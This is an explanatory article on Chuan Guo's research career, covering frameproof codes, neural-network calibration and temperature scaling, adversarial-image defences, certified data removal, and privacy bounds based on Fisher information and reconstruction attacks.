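# Chuan Guo: research career from Cornell and Meta to OpenAI

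## Waterloo, Cornell and the calibration paper (to 2017)

Chuan Guo (郭川) is a researcher at OpenAI who works on the privacy and security of machine learning models. Guo's best-known paper is *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), an early work with Geoff Pleiss, Yu Sun and Kilian Weinberger on how well a neural network's confidence scores match its accuracy. Guo's later work includes a method for deleting a person's data from a model with a mathematical guarantee, and defences for language models against instructions hidden in the text they process.

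Guo studied mathematics and computer science at the University of Waterloo, completed a master's thesis there in 2015 and received a doctorate from Cornell University in 2020. Guo then joined Facebook AI Research, later Meta's Fundamental AI Research team (FAIR), and published from there into 2025. Guo's papers have listed OpenAI as the affiliation since March 2026, when *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026) presented a dataset for training language models to prioritize trusted instructions over untrusted ones. A January 2026 copy of Guo's homepage still names Meta.

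The computer science bibliography dblp lists this Guo as "Chuan Guo 0001", along with eight other researchers of the same name. One of them, listed at Snap Research in New York, works on 3D human motion and also joined Meta in 2025. Co-authors are therefore a more reliable way than employer to tell which Guo wrote a paper.

### From fingerprinting codes to machine learning

At Waterloo, Guo worked with Douglas Stinson on combinatorics, the mathematics of finite arrangements. Guo's master's thesis, *Fingerprinting Codes and Related Combinatorial Structures* (2015), studies codes designed for copyright control. A distributor hides a different codeword, a string of symbols, in every copy of a film or program, so that a leaked copy can be traced to its buyer. Several buyers can try to defeat this by comparing their copies to find where the codewords differ, then making a new copy whose codeword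 takes each symbol from the same position in any one of theirs. A code is w-frameproof if no group of up to w buyers can produce the codeword of a buyer outside the group this way.

With only two symbols, 0 and 1, an easy construction gives buyer number i a 1 in position i and a 0 everywhere else. A coalition without buyer i has only zeros at that position, so it cannot frame that buyer. A code of length N built this way serves only N buyers. In *On tight bounds for binary frameproof codes* (2014), Guo, Stinson and van Trung proved that no code can serve more than N buyers when w is at least 3 and N is between w + 1 and 3w, and that the easy construction is essentially the only one that reaches N. With w = 3 and nine positions, for example, the limit is nine buyers. For the shorter lengths, the proof counts pairs of a buyer and a coalition. Each position protects a limited number of these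 pairs, and N + 1 buyers make more pairs than N positions can protect.

This work has little to do with neural networks, but the frameproof property, like the guarantees in Guo's later work on privacy and deletion, holds against every adversary within a stated limit. Guo also published on palindromes with Jeffrey Shallit, and Guo's homepage lists an Erdős number of 2 (two steps of co-authorship from the mathematician Paul Erdős) as a result of the Waterloo years.

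Kilian Weinberger and Karthik Sridharan jointly supervised Guo's doctorate at Cornell, which ended in a thesis on attacks on machine learning and defences against them. Guo's first papers there were on other topics, including a 2016 paper that improved a measure of the distance between documents and a 2017 paper on Bayesian optimisation, a way of searching for good settings when each trial takes a lot of time or resources.

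### Some basic concepts

A classifier assigns an input, such as an image, to one of K classes. A neural network does this by first computing one number per class, the logits z₁ to z_K, where a larger logit means more support for that class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The model predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the confidence is e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88.

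Training requires a loss, a number that measures how bad an output is. Classifiers usually use the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the right class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The gradient lists how fast the loss changes with each of the network's parameters, and training moves the parameters in many small steps in the direction that lowers the loss.

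An attacker can use the same calculation but take the gradient with respect to the input instead of the parameters. This gradient shows which small changes to the pixels raise the loss fastest. By following it, the attacker can create an adversarial input, an image or text altered on purpose to make a model fail. Xi (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning for Cybersecurity and Computer Vision*, describes the classic case of deep networks misclassifying images after changes too slight for a person to notice.

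Differential privacy concerns the people in the training data. It is a guarantee that adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any output by at most a set factor. Let M be a randomised procedure, such as a training algorithm, and let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in one person's data. Then M is differentially private with privacy parameter ε if, for every set S of possible outputs,

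P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S)

Smaller values of ε mean stronger privacy. At ε = ln 2, about 0.69, the factor is 2, so including one person's data can at most double the probability of an output. A result with a 10% chance without that person's data has at most a 20% chance with it. The bound also holds with D and D′ swapped, so the chance with the data is at least 5%.

### Calibration and how to measure it

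Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Perfect calibration means that

P(prediction is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Calibration matters when a person or another system acts on a model's output. For example, Guo and colleagues wrote that a self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when its camera network is unsure whether there is an obstacle, and that a diagnostic system should pass doubtful cases to a doctor. Both need a confidence score that drops when the model is likely to be wrong.

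No finite test set can check the definition at every value of p. The usual substitute is the expected calibration error, which Guo and colleagues took over from work by Naeini and others in 2015. It sorts the n test predictions into bins B₁ to B_M by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |accuracy(B_m) − confidence(B_m)|

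Suppose a model makes 50 predictions at confidence 0.9 and gets 40 right, then makes 50 at confidence 0.6 and gets 30 right. The first bin has an accuracy of 0.8 and a gap of 0.1, and the second has no gap. The error is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

A model with low calibration error is not necessarily useful. For example, when two classes are equally common, a classifier that ignores its input and always reports 0.5 is perfectly calibrated.

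### An old network and a modern one

Guo, Pleiss and Sun contributed equally to the calibration paper, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2017. The paper is often cited as "Guo et al.", but a note on its first page reads "Equal contribution, alphabetical order". All three gave their addresses for correspondence, and the example code is in Pleiss's GitHub account. Weinberger, who supervised Guo, is the fourth author.

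The Cornell group started from the observation that neural networks had become less well calibrated since 2005, when Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana found them to be well calibrated on two-class problems. On CIFAR-100, a set of tiny images in 100 classes, the group compared a five-layer LeNet, a design from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet from 2016. The ResNet was more accurate, with 28% of its predictions wrong against LeNet's 45%, but it was overconfident, with a calibration error of 16.5% against LeNet's 4.9%.

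The gap in calibration error between old and new networks depended heavily on the dataset and was largest on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, LeNet had an error of 3.0%, compared with 4.6% for the same ResNet design and 3.3% for DenseNet, another modern network. The problem was still general, as most of the networks in the study had errors between 4% and 10%.

To look for causes, the group varied one feature at a time:

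- Depth and width: calibration error grew as they added layers to a ResNet, and again as they added filters to each layer at a fixed depth of 14.
- Batch normalisation, which keeps the values inside a network in a steady range during training: adding it to a six-layer network improved accuracy slightly and worsened calibration.
- Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters: using less of it hurt calibration in the 110-layer ResNet. Calibration kept improving with more weight decay well past the point of best accuracy.

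The group wrote that they could not claim causality, and they left open why these features have the effect, but they did offer a mechanism. Once a large network classifies nearly every training image correctly, it can still lower its loss by becoming more confident. Raising the probability of the right class from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010 without changing the prediction. The extra confidence does no harm on the training images, where the answers are right, but it does on new images, where many are wrong.

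The training curves of a ResNet on CIFAR-100 fit this account. Late in training, the loss on test images began to rise while the share of wrong predictions kept falling, from 29% to 27%. Choosing the network with the best accuracy would therefore have meant accepting worse probabilities than it gave earlier in training.

### Temperature scaling

The remedy, temperature scaling, adjusts a trained network's logits without changing its weights. It divides every logit by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. Higher values flatten the probabilities towards 1/K for each of the K classes, and values close to 0 push the top class's probability towards 1. For example, logits of 2 and 0 give a confidence of 0.88 at T = 1 and 0.73 at T = 2.

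To fit T, one freezes the network's parameters, computes the logits for a set of labelled examples not used in training, and picks the T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood. This loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so an overconfident network ends up with a T above 1. Because T is a single number, the search takes a fraction of a second. Accuracy does not change, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number does not affect which one is largest.

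Guo and colleagues reported these results, among others, with 15 bins:

| Network | Dataset | Wrong predictions, before and after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 5 layers | CIFAR-100 | 44.92% | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| ResNet, 110 layers | CIFAR-100 | 27.83% | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| DenseNet, 161 layers | ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 22.57% | 6.28% | 1.99% |
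| ResNet, 152 layers | ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 22.31% | 5.48% | 1.86% |

Surprisingly, more flexible corrections did no better than temperature scaling. Matrix scaling applies a full linear transformation to the logits, which for 100 classes requires fitting about 10,000 parameters on 5,000 images. It overfitted, and the ResNet's calibration error on CIFAR-100 rose from its uncorrected level to 25.49%. Vector scaling, with a separate factor for each class, learned nearly identical factors, so it was almost equivalent to temperature scaling. Histogram binning, which replaces the confidences in each bin with the accuracy observed there, reduced the calibration error to 2.66% but changed many predictions, raising the share that were wrong from 28% to 35%.

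"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" states that temperature scaling beat all other methods on the image tasks, but its results are more mixed. On a dataset of car models, for example, calibration error was 1.74% with histogram binning and 2.35% with temperature scaling. On the Reuters news articles, where the error was already under 1%, temperature scaling made it very slightly worse. Temperature scaling was still a strong default, and it took by far the least computation.

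Using a single number also limits the method, because it moves every confidence in the same direction. If the earlier example has two classes, lowering the 0.9 predictions to their true accuracy of 0.8 takes a T of about 1.58. That T also lowers the 0.6 predictions, which already matched their accuracy, to 0.56. The method works well when a network is overconfident at every confidence level, as these networks were.

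The method is a special case of a correction that John Platt published in 1999. Temperatures were already used in statistical mechanics and in knowledge distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one, but the group knew of no earlier use for calibration. Their contribution was to show that the leading networks had become badly calibrated and that a simple correction fixed most of the problem.

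### What later studies found

The expected calibration error has turned out to be an unreliable measure. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) discusses two opposing biases in its estimation. Gaps between confidence and accuracy cancel out when they have opposite signs within a bin, which makes the estimate too low. Bins with few predictions have noisy accuracies, which makes the estimate too high, though this bias is smaller for more accurate models. When the Google team compared ResNets of one family after temperature scaling, the more accurate ones looked better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins.

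The main result of 2017 still holds. The drop from 16.53% to 1.26% is too large for the choice of bins to explain, and the negative log-likelihood, which uses no bins, also fell on the same test images, from 1.50 to 1.04. Differences of a few tenths of a point between correction methods are much less reliable.

The paper's broader claim that modern networks are poorly calibrated has held up less well. Minderer and colleagues measured 180 image models from 16 families and found no general trend for newer or more accurate networks to be worse calibrated. Vision transformers, which process images with an architecture first designed for text, were among the best calibrated both before and after temperature scaling. Within most families, larger models still had somewhat higher calibration error on ordinary test images, as in 2017, but usually had lower error on heavily corrupted images. The amount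 of pretraining data did not explain the differences between families. For one ResNet, increasing it from 1.3 million to 300 million images left the calibration error after temperature scaling at 1.85%. The team suspected that the differences came from the architecture itself. This evidence suggests that the 2017 finding applies better to the convolutional networks of its period than to deep learning as a whole.

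A very similar pattern has since appeared in language models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open-weight models on multiple-choice questions, both in their base form, which only continues text, and after the further training that turns them into assistants. The assistant versions, used in the normal chat format, were more accurate, but their calibration error was 15.8 percentage points higher on average. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, accuracy rose from 63% to 69% and calibration error from 6.6% to 16.7%. These errors cover the probabilities of all four answer options, so they are not comparable with the 2017 figures. Most of the increase in calibration error came from the training, and a smaller part came from the chat format. The models also assigned higher confidence to an answer when it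 appeared as their own reply than when the user supplied it.

The cause may be broadly similar too, since training again rewards accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points to benchmarks that give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so even a blind guess has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Experiments in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) suggest that the reward matters. Small language models trained with a reward for correctness alone became overconfident, while rewards built on the Brier score, the squared difference between stated confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), gave good calibration in most of the tests. A model that is right with probability p gets its best expected Brier score by stating a confidence of exactly p.

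Temperature scaling remains in use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends it as the simplest and most effective correction after training, though the guide wrongly implies that the 2017 experiments included transformers. The method is harder to apply to chatbots. Guo and colleagues assumed that the held-out examples used to fit T come from the same distribution as the model's later inputs, and no such set is available for a system that can be asked anything. *BaseCal* (2026) describes an earlier method that works around this by choosing the temperature so that the assistant's probabilities match those of its better-calibrated base model.

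## Doctoral work with Facebook AI Research (2017 to 2020)

In 2017, the year of the calibration paper, Guo also began publishing with Laurens van der Maaten, a research scientist at Facebook AI Research in New York. Van der Maaten had already worked with Cornell researchers and, according to his Meta profile, shared a best paper award with them at the 2017 CVPR computer vision conference. Weinberger co-wrote that paper, which introduced DenseNet, one of the networks in the calibration study.

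Guo worked at two companies during the doctorate. Guo was at Facebook AI Research during the work on *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017), according to a footnote in the paper. A similar note in *Breaking the Glass Ceiling for Embedding-Based Classifiers for Large Output Spaces* (Guo, Mousavi and colleagues, 2019) reads "Work done at Google". Both stays were probably internships, the usual arrangement for doctoral students, but neither paper uses the word or gives dates. The record shows only joint authorship for two later papers with Facebook researchers: the November 2019 paper on certified removal, which gives Guo's address as Cornell, and a January 2020 paper on secure computation, listed on dblp.

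The Google paper is about classifiers that choose among hundreds of thousands of labels, as in product recommendation. Many such classifiers compress each input into a short list of numbers, an embedding, and researchers had blamed this compression for the classifiers' poor accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that a simple embedding model reached near-perfect accuracy on its training data but did much worse on new data. The problem was therefore overfitting, and they reduced it with a training penalty that keeps the embeddings of labels close together if the labels often occur together.

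### Altering images before classification

The 2017 Facebook paper proposed defending against adversarial inputs by altering every image before classifying it. The alteration may destroy the attacker's small changes while leaving the content recognisable.

Guo and colleagues tried five alterations. Three were simple: cropping and rescaling, JPEG compression, and storing each pixel value with fewer bits. The other two rebuild the image:

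- Total variance minimisation keeps a random half of the pixels and constructs the smoothest image that roughly fits them.
- Image quilting replaces the picture with a patchwork of similar-looking pieces, each five pixels by five, from a database of a million pieces of clean images.

The tests used ImageNet and a 50-layer ResNet that classified 76% of clean images correctly. Four standard attacks fooled the undefended model in nearly all cases. Averaging its predictions over 30 random crops raised accuracy on attacked images to 40–60%, and the two rebuilding methods raised it to 30–40%.

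The defences worked much better when the networks were also trained on altered images. The best system combined cropping with both rebuilding methods and used a different network, Inception-v4. It correctly classified 75% of clean images and 70% to 72% of attacked ones, though the attacks had been computed against the original ResNet. When the attacker could compute attacks against the retrained networks, the best defences classified at most about half of the images correctly.

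The paper argued that the rebuilding methods would be hard to get around because they are random and an attacker cannot easily compute gradients through them. But in every experiment the attacker did not know about the alteration. This is a serious gap, especially since the paper faulted other defences for violating Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that the defence failed against attacks adapted to it, as did most of the other defences they examined from the same conference. Guo also worked on attacks that need no access to a model's parameters, publishing *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* with Weinberger and three others in 2019.

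### The deletion problem

Many computer vision models learn from photos people have posted online. If someone later asks the website to delete a photo, the website can remove the file, but a model trained on it may still hold information about it. The same problem comes up when a company discovers that an attacker has planted harmful examples in its training data. Retraining the model from scratch without the deleted data solves the problem, but doing so for every request can be very expensive.

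In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019), Guo, Goldstein and colleagues looked for a method that took less computation but still came with a guarantee. Guo's three co-authors, Tom Goldstein, Awni Hannun and van der Maaten, were all at Facebook AI Research. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2020.

Certified removal is a guarantee that a model after deletion is nearly indistinguishable from one never trained on the deleted data. Let A be a randomised training algorithm, D a dataset and x one example in it. A removal procedure M takes the trained model A(D), the dataset and x, and returns an updated model. It achieves ε-certified removal if, for every D, every x in D and every set T of possible models,

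e^(−ε) ≤ P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) / P(A(D without x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε

The denominator is the probability of a result when the model is retrained from scratch without x. At ε = 0.1, for example, a result with a 10% chance under retraining has about a 9% to 11% chance after removal. Someone who inspects the updated model therefore learns very little about whether x was ever in the data. A looser version allows each probability to exceed its bound by a small amount δ.

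Updated parameters can be close to the retrained ones and still reveal that a deleted example was in the training data. Suppose that every training example has a feature of its own, and that the feature's weight is exactly zero unless the example is in the data. A deletion method that shrinks this weight from 1 to 0.001 comes very close to the retrained model, but the weight would be exactly zero if the example had never been used.

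The inequality has the same form as differential privacy, and differential privacy is enough to satisfy it, because if one example barely affects the trained model, M can return the model unchanged. A model can also satisfy the inequality without being differentially private. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples and gives each new input the label of the most similar one. It is not differentially private, but deleting a stored example is instant and gives ε = 0.

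Differential privacy protects everyone in the data in advance but usually reduces accuracy a lot. Retraining doesn't reduce accuracy but takes a lot of computation. Certified removal is a compromise between the two, and it protects only the people whose data is deleted.

### The Newton update

The method applies to linear models, which multiply each input feature by a weight and add up the results. Training minimises

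L(w) = Σ ℓ(w·x_i, y_i) + (λn/2)·‖w‖²

Here ℓ is the loss on one of the n examples, and λ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. The loss has to be convex, meaning its graph never curves downwards. Convexity and the penalty together give L a single minimum, w*.

At w* the gradients of all the examples, each with its share of the penalty, add up to zero. Deleting an example takes its gradient Δ out of the sum and leaves −Δ, so w* is no longer the minimum. To find the new one, the method uses the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the remaining loss, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. The Newton update is

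w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ

The simplest case is fitting a mean to numbers such as 1, 2 and 6, with no penalty and a loss of (w − y)²/2 for each number y. The total loss is smallest at w = 3, where the gradients w − y are 2, 1 and −3. Deleting the 6 removes the gradient of −3. Each of the two remaining numbers contributes 1 to the second derivative, so H = 2, and the update gives 3 + (−3)/2 = 1.5, which is the mean of 1 and 2 and exactly what retraining would give.

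The update is exact here because the loss is quadratic, which makes its gradient linear and H constant. The same is true of least-squares regression, so the method achieves ε = 0 there.

In logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, the second derivative changes with w, so a Newton step based on its value at the old minimum misses the new one. Suppose a logistic model without features estimates a probability of 0.75 from three successes and one failure. After one success is deleted, retraining gives 0.667, but the Newton update gives 0.658. At that point the gradients of the remaining examples add up to −0.026 instead of zero.

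Guo and colleagues call this remainder the gradient residual and prove that its length is at most

4γC² / (λ²(n − 1))

C is the largest gradient that a single example can have, and γ limits how fast the loss's second derivative can change (1/4 for logistic regression). The remainder shrinks as the dataset grows, because one example then moves the weights less. In practice this worst-case limit is far too high. The paper derives a second limit from the actual data and the size of each update. In the experiments, this second limit was several orders of magnitude lower.

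### Hiding the remainder

Even a tiny remainder can reveal the deleted example, because the remainder's direction depends on that example. To prevent this, the algorithm draws a random noise vector b from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ before training, then minimises L(w) + b·w. At the trained weights, the gradient of the original loss is therefore −b instead of zero.

After a deletion, that gradient is −b plus the remainder. Someone who has the model and all the remaining data can compute this sum, but the guarantee depends on b staying secret so that they cannot tell how much of the sum is noise. As long as the remainder is small compared with σ, the sum is almost as likely to have come from a model that never saw the example.

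Remainders add up over successive deletions, so the method keeps a running total of their upper limits. It may continue until the total exceeds

σε / c, where c = √(2 ln(1.5/δ))

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, c is about 4.4, and the budget is about 0.23σ. A deletion that would exceed the budget triggers retraining from scratch with new noise. A larger σ therefore allows more deletions but makes the model less accurate. A stronger weight penalty also allows more deletions, because it makes the remainders smaller, but it can also reduce accuracy.

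### How well it worked

The team measured the time for a deletion in four settings:

| Data and task | Input to the linear model | Time to delete | Time to retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, telling handwritten 3s from 8s | Pixels | 0.04 s | 15.6 s |
| LSUN, ten types of scene | Features from a network trained on public images | 0.48 s | 124 s |
| SST, positive or negative film reviews | Features from RoBERTa, a public language model | 0.07 s | 61.5 s |
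| SVHN, digits in photos of house numbers | Features from a differentially private network | 0.27 s | 1.5 hours |

The LSUN test had a million training images. At ε = 1, the model could handle more than 10,000 deletions before it needed retraining, but its accuracy was 83.3%, compared with 88.6% for an ordinary model. The paper calls this a small drop, but the error rate rose by almost half, from 11.4% to 16.7%.

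The time saved depends on how quickly deletions have to happen. Retraining the LSUN model after each of 10,000 requests would take about two weeks, whereas the updates take 80 minutes. A company that can process requests in a daily batch could retrain the linear model in two minutes and keep full accuracy.

On MNIST, the examples that needed the largest updates were oddly shaped digits, and those that needed the smallest were typical 3s and 8s. This suggests that unusual examples, which a model is also most likely to memorise, use up the budget fastest.

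The SVHN experiment addressed the case where the feature network is itself trained on private data. The team trained that network with differential privacy and put a linear model with certified removal on top, so the overall ε is the sum of the values for the two parts. For a total ε of about 0.1 and up to ten deletions, this design reached 71.2% accuracy. A network trained entirely with differential privacy reached 22.7%, because the heavier noise also affected its final layer.

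### Which models it covers

The guarantee holds only for convex losses, which rules out training a whole neural network this way. A network's loss has many local minima, and removing one example could lead training to a different one, which a single Newton step cannot account for. Inverting the Hessian is also a problem, because it has one row and one column per parameter, and the time needed grows with the cube of the number of parameters.

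Using a fixed feature network avoids both problems, but the certificate for the linear layer does not cover deletion requests for the data used to train that network. The features for LSUN came from a network trained on a billion Instagram images. The experiment treats these images as public data that nobody will ask to remove, although the paper opens with a very similar case, photos by users of the image-sharing site Flickr.

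SISA is an exact alternative for deep networks. It splits the data into several parts, trains a separate network on each and combines their predictions. A deletion then requires retraining only one network, though this can still take a lot of computation.

### Can an outsider check a deletion?

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that nobody can prove from a model alone that training data has been deleted from it. Neural networks learn from small batches of examples, and each step uses only the batch's average gradient, which can be the same for different batches. For example, two examples with gradients of 1 and 3 have the same effect as two with gradients of 2. Training can therefore produce the same parameters with or without a person's photo in the dataset.

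A full training log does not solve the problem. Suppose a company has to hand over every intermediate version of its model and the batch used at each step, so that an auditor can recompute the steps. A dishonest company can keep the original model and edit the log, replacing each batch that contains the deleted example with another that gives nearly the same update. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

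Thudi and colleagues conclude that deletion is a property of the algorithm and that an outsider has to check which algorithm the company ran. This objection applies more strongly to methods that aim only for parameters close to the retrained ones than to certified removal, whose definition compares the probabilities of an algorithm's outputs. They accept that certified methods give rigorous guarantees, but point out that someone still has to verify that the company used one. For Guo's method, an auditor would have to confirm that the company drew the noise before training, kept it secret and retrained when the budget ran out.

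Verification was still a problem in later work. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) argues that definitions that compare a model with a retrained one generally cannot be audited, because the retrained model is unknown. It proposes a statistical test of the model's outputs instead. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) cites a 2024 paper, "Verification of machine unlearning is fragile".

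Researchers have made more progress in extending certified removal to other kinds of models. The same 2026 paper cites several recent works on certified removal for neural networks and other models with non-convex losses. *Factor Decorrelation Enhanced Data Removal from Deep Predictive Models* (2025) builds on certified removal, using small local updates to approximate the predictions of a retrained deep model. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) addresses cases where a company no longer has the original training data, which Guo's method needs to compute the Hessian.

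The 2020 method cannot be applied to a whole large language model, because the loss is not convex and the Hessian of a model with 8 billion parameters would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. Developers can instead train the model further so that it stops producing certain material. This takes far less computation than retraining from scratch, but on its own it gives no guarantee like ε that the information is gone.

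### The 2020 thesis

Guo's doctoral thesis is titled *Threats and Countermeasures in Machine Learning Applications*. Thorsten Joachims served on the committee with Guo's two supervisors. The title fits most of Guo's publications after 2017, when calibration was no longer the main subject. Besides the papers on adversarial inputs and deletion, Guo wrote one with Ruihan Wu and Weinberger in 2020 about hiding one neural network inside another, which could let an attacker distribute a harmful model inside a harmless-looking one. The secure computation paper from the same year, written with van der Maaten, Hannun and three others, is about several parties computing a result together without showing each other their data.

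## Privacy research at Meta (2020 to 2025)

Guo had joined Facebook AI Research by February 2021. *Measuring Data Leakage in Machine-Learning Models with Fisher Information* (Hannun, Guo and van der Maaten, 2021), released that month, lists Facebook AI Research as the affiliation of all three authors. Facebook took the name Meta later that year. Guo's homepage gives the job title as research scientist. Many of Guo's papers from these years are about how much someone can learn about the training data from a model.

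Guo often wrote papers with van der Maaten and with Kamalika Chaudhuri, a researcher at Meta and the University of California San Diego. dblp lists ten papers by Guo and van der Maaten, nine of them released by January 2022. Guo's first paper with Chaudhuri came out that month. The two released fourteen more by March 2025, the last on privacy leaks by web agents.

Chaudhuri's research had influenced Guo's methods before they worked together. A 2011 paper by Chaudhuri, Claire Monteleoni and Anand Sarwate described two ways to train a linear model privately, by adding noise either to the finished weights (output perturbation) or to the function that training minimises (objective perturbation). Certified removal relies on objective perturbation, while the papers on leakage mostly use output perturbation.

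### Fisher information

Differential privacy gives a worst-case guarantee that holds for every possible dataset, but it does not show which people in an actual dataset are most exposed. To measure exposure for individual examples, Hannun, Guo and van der Maaten used a measure from classical statistics.

Fisher information measures how strongly the distribution of an observation depends on an unknown quantity. Here the observation is the trained model h, and the unknown quantity is a value z in the training data, such as one pixel of an image:

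I(z) = −E[∂² log p(h | z) / ∂z²]

p(h | z) is the probability density of getting model h when the data contains z, and E averages over the randomness in training. If changing the pixel would hardly change which models are likely, I(z) is small. With several unknown values, I is a matrix. The paper defines the Fisher information loss η as the square root of its largest singular value.

The Cramér–Rao bound turns this into a limit on attackers. It applies to unbiased estimates, which are right on average over the training noise whatever the true value is. For any such estimate ẑ,

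Var(ẑ) ≥ 1/η²

Suppose a company publishes the average salary of 100 people after adding noise with a standard deviation of €100. An attacker knows 99 of the salaries and wants the last one. Changing that salary by €1 changes the average by €0.01, so η = (1/100)/100 = 0.0001, and no unbiased estimate of the salary can have a standard deviation below €10,000. Multiplying the published average by 100 and subtracting the known salaries gives an estimate with exactly this standard deviation.

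For a linear model with noise of standard deviation σ added to its weights, η is the size of the weights' response to a small change in the example, divided by σ. Computing that response requires inverting the same Hessian as in certified removal, since both methods calculate how much one example moves the weights.

In the experiments, typical handwritten 1s had the smallest η and oddly shaped digits had the largest. Examples with a low η always had a low training loss, but some examples with a low loss had a high η, so checking only the loss can miss people whose data is exposed. The team also evened out the leakage by repeatedly lowering the training weight of examples with a high η. In a logistic regression that distinguished planes from cars, this made η equal for all examples and lowered accuracy only from 79.9% to 79.1%.

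Another test used a model that predicts a patient's dose of the blood thinner warfarin. The attacker tried two ways to infer which of three variants of a gene a patient had. Adding enough noise to lower the average η to about 0.001 protected against both attacks, with little effect on the dose predictions.

The paper won the best paper award at the 2021 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. Its main weakness is the assumption that an attacker's estimates are unbiased. Real attackers know what photos or salaries usually look like, and using that knowledge biases their guesses towards typical values. Hannun and colleagues acknowledged this, and noted that a biased attacker who estimates several values at once can have a lower total error.

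### From membership to reconstruction

An attacker using membership inference tries to find out whether a known example was in the training data, while one using reconstruction tries to recover an unknown example. Membership alone can be sensitive, as when a dataset covers patients with one illness. In other cases, only the content is sensitive. For example, a phone's presence on a network is not secret, but its location may be.

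Under differential privacy, an attacker who starts with even odds can guess membership correctly with a probability of at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is 88% at ε = 2. In *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning*, Guo, Karrer and colleagues (2022) pointed out that practically all private training methods of the time needed an ε of at least 2 for reasonable accuracy on MNIST. They looked for a guarantee against reconstruction that would still be meaningful at such values of ε.

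Let the target example have d values, with r_i the range of the i-th. Their main theorem says that the attacker's expected squared error per value is at least

(r₁² + … + r_d²) / (4d(e^ε − 1))

The theorem assumes the following:

- The attacker has the model and knows the training algorithm and every training example except the target.
- The attacker's estimate is unbiased.
- Training satisfies a form of differential privacy that limits the average ratio between the probabilities of a model under two neighbouring datasets. Ordinary differential privacy, which limits every ratio, implies this with the same ε.

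The proof treats reconstruction as statistical estimation and uses the Hammersley–Chapman–Robbins bound, a relative of the Cramér–Rao bound. It compares a pixel's true value with another possible value at least half the range away. An unbiased estimate must average to the right answer in both cases, even though privacy makes the resulting models look much alike, so it has to vary a lot. Its variance must be at least the squared distance between the two values divided by e^ε − 1, and squaring half the range gives the factor of 1/4. Guo, Chaudhuri and van der Maaten returned to this bound in a 2024 paper with two other researchers.

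For pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the limit is 1/(4(e^ε − 1)):

| ε | Minimum squared error per pixel | Its square root | Highest chance of guessing membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.38 | 1.54 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 0.146 | 0.38 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.039 | 0.20 | 88% |
| 10 | 0.000011 | 0.003 | 99.995% |

The value at ε = 0.1 depends heavily on the assumption that the attacker is unbiased. An attacker who guesses mid-grey for every pixel never has a squared error above 0.25, but the limit does not apply because that guess is biased. At ε = 10 the theorem offers no useful protection, because an error of 0.003 is smaller than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

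The guarantee is most useful at intermediate values of ε. If the secret is an age from 0 to 100, an unbiased estimate at ε = 2 has a standard deviation of at least 20 years, even though the attacker may guess membership correctly 88% of the time.

Fisher information gave much stronger limits for the same models. A private classifier of handwritten 0s and 1s with ε = 2.49 was 99.95% accurate. The theorem's minimum squared error was about 0.02, while the Fisher limit was above 1 for every training image. The team then reduced the noise until ε was 2.5 million and ran an attack. It recovered the images with the highest Fisher information perfectly and failed on those with the lowest. For a few images, the error was below the supposed minimum, probably because the attack was biased.

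Guo and colleagues also extended Fisher information loss to neural networks trained with DP-SGD, the standard method for private deep learning. At each training step, DP-SGD shortens each example's gradient if it exceeds a fixed length, sums the gradients and adds random noise. The Fisher calculation requires second derivatives at every step, so it takes a lot of computation for large models.

### What the attacker already knows

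Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, released the same month, also assumed an attacker who knows all the training data except one example. They added what the attacker believes about that example before seeing the model. Let κ be the best chance of a successful reconstruction without the model. With a model trained under ε-differential privacy, the chance is at most

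κ · e^ε

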